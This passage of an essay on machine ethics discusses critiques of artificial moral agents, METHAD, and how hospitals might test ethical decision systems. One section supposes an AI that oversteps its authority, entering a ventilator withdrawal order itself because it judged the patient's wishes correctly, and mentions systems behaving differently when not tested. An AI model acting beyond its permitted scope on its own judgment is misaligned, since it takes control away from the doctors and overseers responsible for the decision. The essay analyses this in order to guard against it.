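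Semler compares human and artificial agents that are equally competent, so we cannot infer from her argument how many extra mistakes a family should accept to have a doctor who can feel regret. Better decisions by a machine might outweigh the reason she gives for preferring a person. She also leaves open whether anyone has a right to a human decision. Her argument applies only to agents without consciousness. If a later system were conscious, its feelings would weaken her reasons for excluding it, and its welfare would raise new questions about whether to use it at all.

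### How much moral ability a job requires

Another approach is to ask how much moral ability a particular job requires. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined six reasons researchers give for building such machines: that they are inevitable, would prevent harm, would earn public trust, would prevent immoral use, would reason better than people, and would teach us about human morality. An important part of their critique is that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a system that estimates the risk that someone on the phone is having a heart attack. A life may depend on the call, but a person makes the final decision.

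Several researchers in the field replied separately in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the research was valuable but agreed on little else.

Poulsen wants moral machines because there are too few human carers and because good care depends on what a particular person values. He rejects the argument that they should be built because they are inevitable. A care robot that cannot tell that an old man needs company may look after his body and leave him lonely. But Poulsen would give such robots only "limited moral freedom", letting them make ethical decisions only in situations fixed in advance. He would not normally make a surgical robot a moral agent, because safe design is enough in that case and a patient might be hurt if the robot stopped to reconsider its task halfway through an operation.

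Susan and Michael Anderson, who built MedEthEx, consider the need for machine ethics inevitable because developers are already building autonomous machines whose actions matter morally. They would keep people involved where there is no agreement on the ethics. They also consider it an advantage that such machines are not full moral agents, because they do not want machines to be able to act unethically, and they want the blame for bad behaviour to fall on the designers and builders.

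Fabio Fossa argues that the need for a moral machine depends on the task. If a task requires moral agency when a person does it, a hospital that hands the whole task to an autonomous machine also hands over a moral role, whatever it calls the machine. Ben Byford adds that in some areas, such as driving, people cannot react quickly enough to make a considered decision. Keeping a person in charge, as with Corti, would not work in those areas.

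These replies leave van Wynsberghe and Robbins's distinction standing, and it is useful in a hospital. Consider four programs that might affect the woman's care:

- One searches her records for a directive. It needs to recognise the document, but it need not understand why anyone should respect it.
- One compares her prognosis with a threshold that a committee has chosen. It needs no moral reasoning as long as someone else catches the cases that the committee did not foresee.
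- One reads the whole file and recommends a course of action to her doctor. It needs to notice and weigh many considerations, though the doctor may correct its mistakes.
- One runs the ward at night. It adjusts treatment, moves patients between beds, and decides whom to telephone and what to tell them. It will meet situations that nobody listed, and some of its mistakes will take effect before anyone sees them.

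The last program needs something close to the full set of moral reasoning capacities, and the search program needs almost none. The claim that machines must have these capacities to apply ethical principles is therefore too broad, but it becomes more plausible as hospitals use capable systems for more varied work. A more capable system may have fewer moral limitations and still be less adequate for its job if the hospital has given it a much harder one. The hospital can then improve the system's moral reasoning or give it a narrower job. Narrowing the job is often cheaper and easier to check.

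Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to *Responses to a Critique*, thinks a machine that could acquire knowledge in any area, including social relationships, would need moral knowledge and the ability to make moral decisions. He adds that such a machine should never be free to set aside moral thinking for its own advantage, as people do when they knowingly break a moral rule.

### Ability without restraint

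Rosas's condition concerns how a system uses its abilities, so a more capable system would not necessarily meet it. For example, a company might build a highly capable model and then find in tests that it does not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

The tests might not show why the model went too far. It could have misunderstood the limits people set, or it could have understood them but given more weight to finishing its task. Better understanding would help in the first case but might not in the second. In either case, the company could not rely on the model to stay within those limits, however capable it was.

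Suppose the hospital system is permitted only to recommend. It correctly concludes that the woman would have refused the ventilator, then finds that her doctor is busy until morning and that it can enter the order itself. If it does, it exceeds its authority, even if its judgment about her wishes is excellent. A junior doctor who did the same would be in serious trouble even if the consultant later agreed with the decision.

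Better moral reasoning might make such a system more restrained, because the system might understand why the order should wait for the doctor. But better reasoning might also make it more confident that waiting is wrong. A less able program would never have found a way to enter the order. So the hospital should test restraint separately from judgment and not rely on restraint alone. If the system has no access to the ventilator orders, it can't enter one, whatever it concludes.

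### From advice to decision

Meier and colleagues did not intend METHAD to be used unsupervised in the foreseeable future, and they said any such system must come with ways to override its decisions and appeal against them. A hospital would need several kinds of evidence before letting a system decide, and a high average score would be only part of that evidence.

A fair test would compare the program with the doctors who would otherwise decide, under the conditions they work in, rather than with an ideal committee. The alternative to the program may be a tired doctor at four in the morning. Researchers could begin with a silent trial, in which the program records its decision for every real case but nobody on the ward sees it. People who do not know which decisions came from the program could then judge its decisions alongside the doctors'. The trial would also reveal cases that depend on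 facts the program never received.

A hospital would need to know that the program can identify cases it should not decide. METHAD's designers hoped that outputs near the middle of its scale from 0 to 1 would indicate borderline cases. A hospital could let such a program decide only when the output is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and send everything else to a person. Under this rule, if METHAD's early mistake about competent refusals had come with an output of 0.5, a person would have seen the case. But the rule does not catch wrong answers with outputs close to 0 or 1. Testers would have to include unusual patients, such as the contented woman who had lost her speech years before, and count how often the program decided their cases instead of sending them to a person.

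It takes many trials to show that a system rarely oversteps its authority. If a system did so in 1% of cases, testers who ran 300 trials would have about a 5% chance of seeing no violations, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. A clean record over 300 trials is therefore good evidence only that the rate is below about 1%. A hospital that wanted similar evidence for a rate below 1 in 10,000 would need about 30,000 clean trials. Even then, the results would be useful only if the trials resembled real work and the system behaved the same way when it was not being tested.

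How the program reaches its decisions also matters to the people affected. Meier and colleagues cite research in which people cared as much about the fairness of a procedure as about the fairness of its result, whether or not they agreed with the result. A hospital could find out whether families understand how the program decides, whether they can correct the information it uses, and whether appeals are quick enough to help a patient whose ventilator is due to be turned off the same day.

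A hospital that lets a program make ethical decisions should start with ones that people can reverse. The program might decide to call an ethics consultant, or to continue treatment overnight until a relative arrives. If it did this well for a year, the hospital could consider letting it apply clear directives to cases on which doctors, ethicists and patients' representatives all agree. Decisions to withdraw a ventilator would come last, because nobody can correct a mistaken withdrawal.

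The woman's case would probably not qualify even then. The trials could show that a program estimates prognoses well, reads directives carefully and stays within its authority, but not that it was right about whether a 10% chance of survival amounts to hope, because the people who would have to judge its answer disagree.
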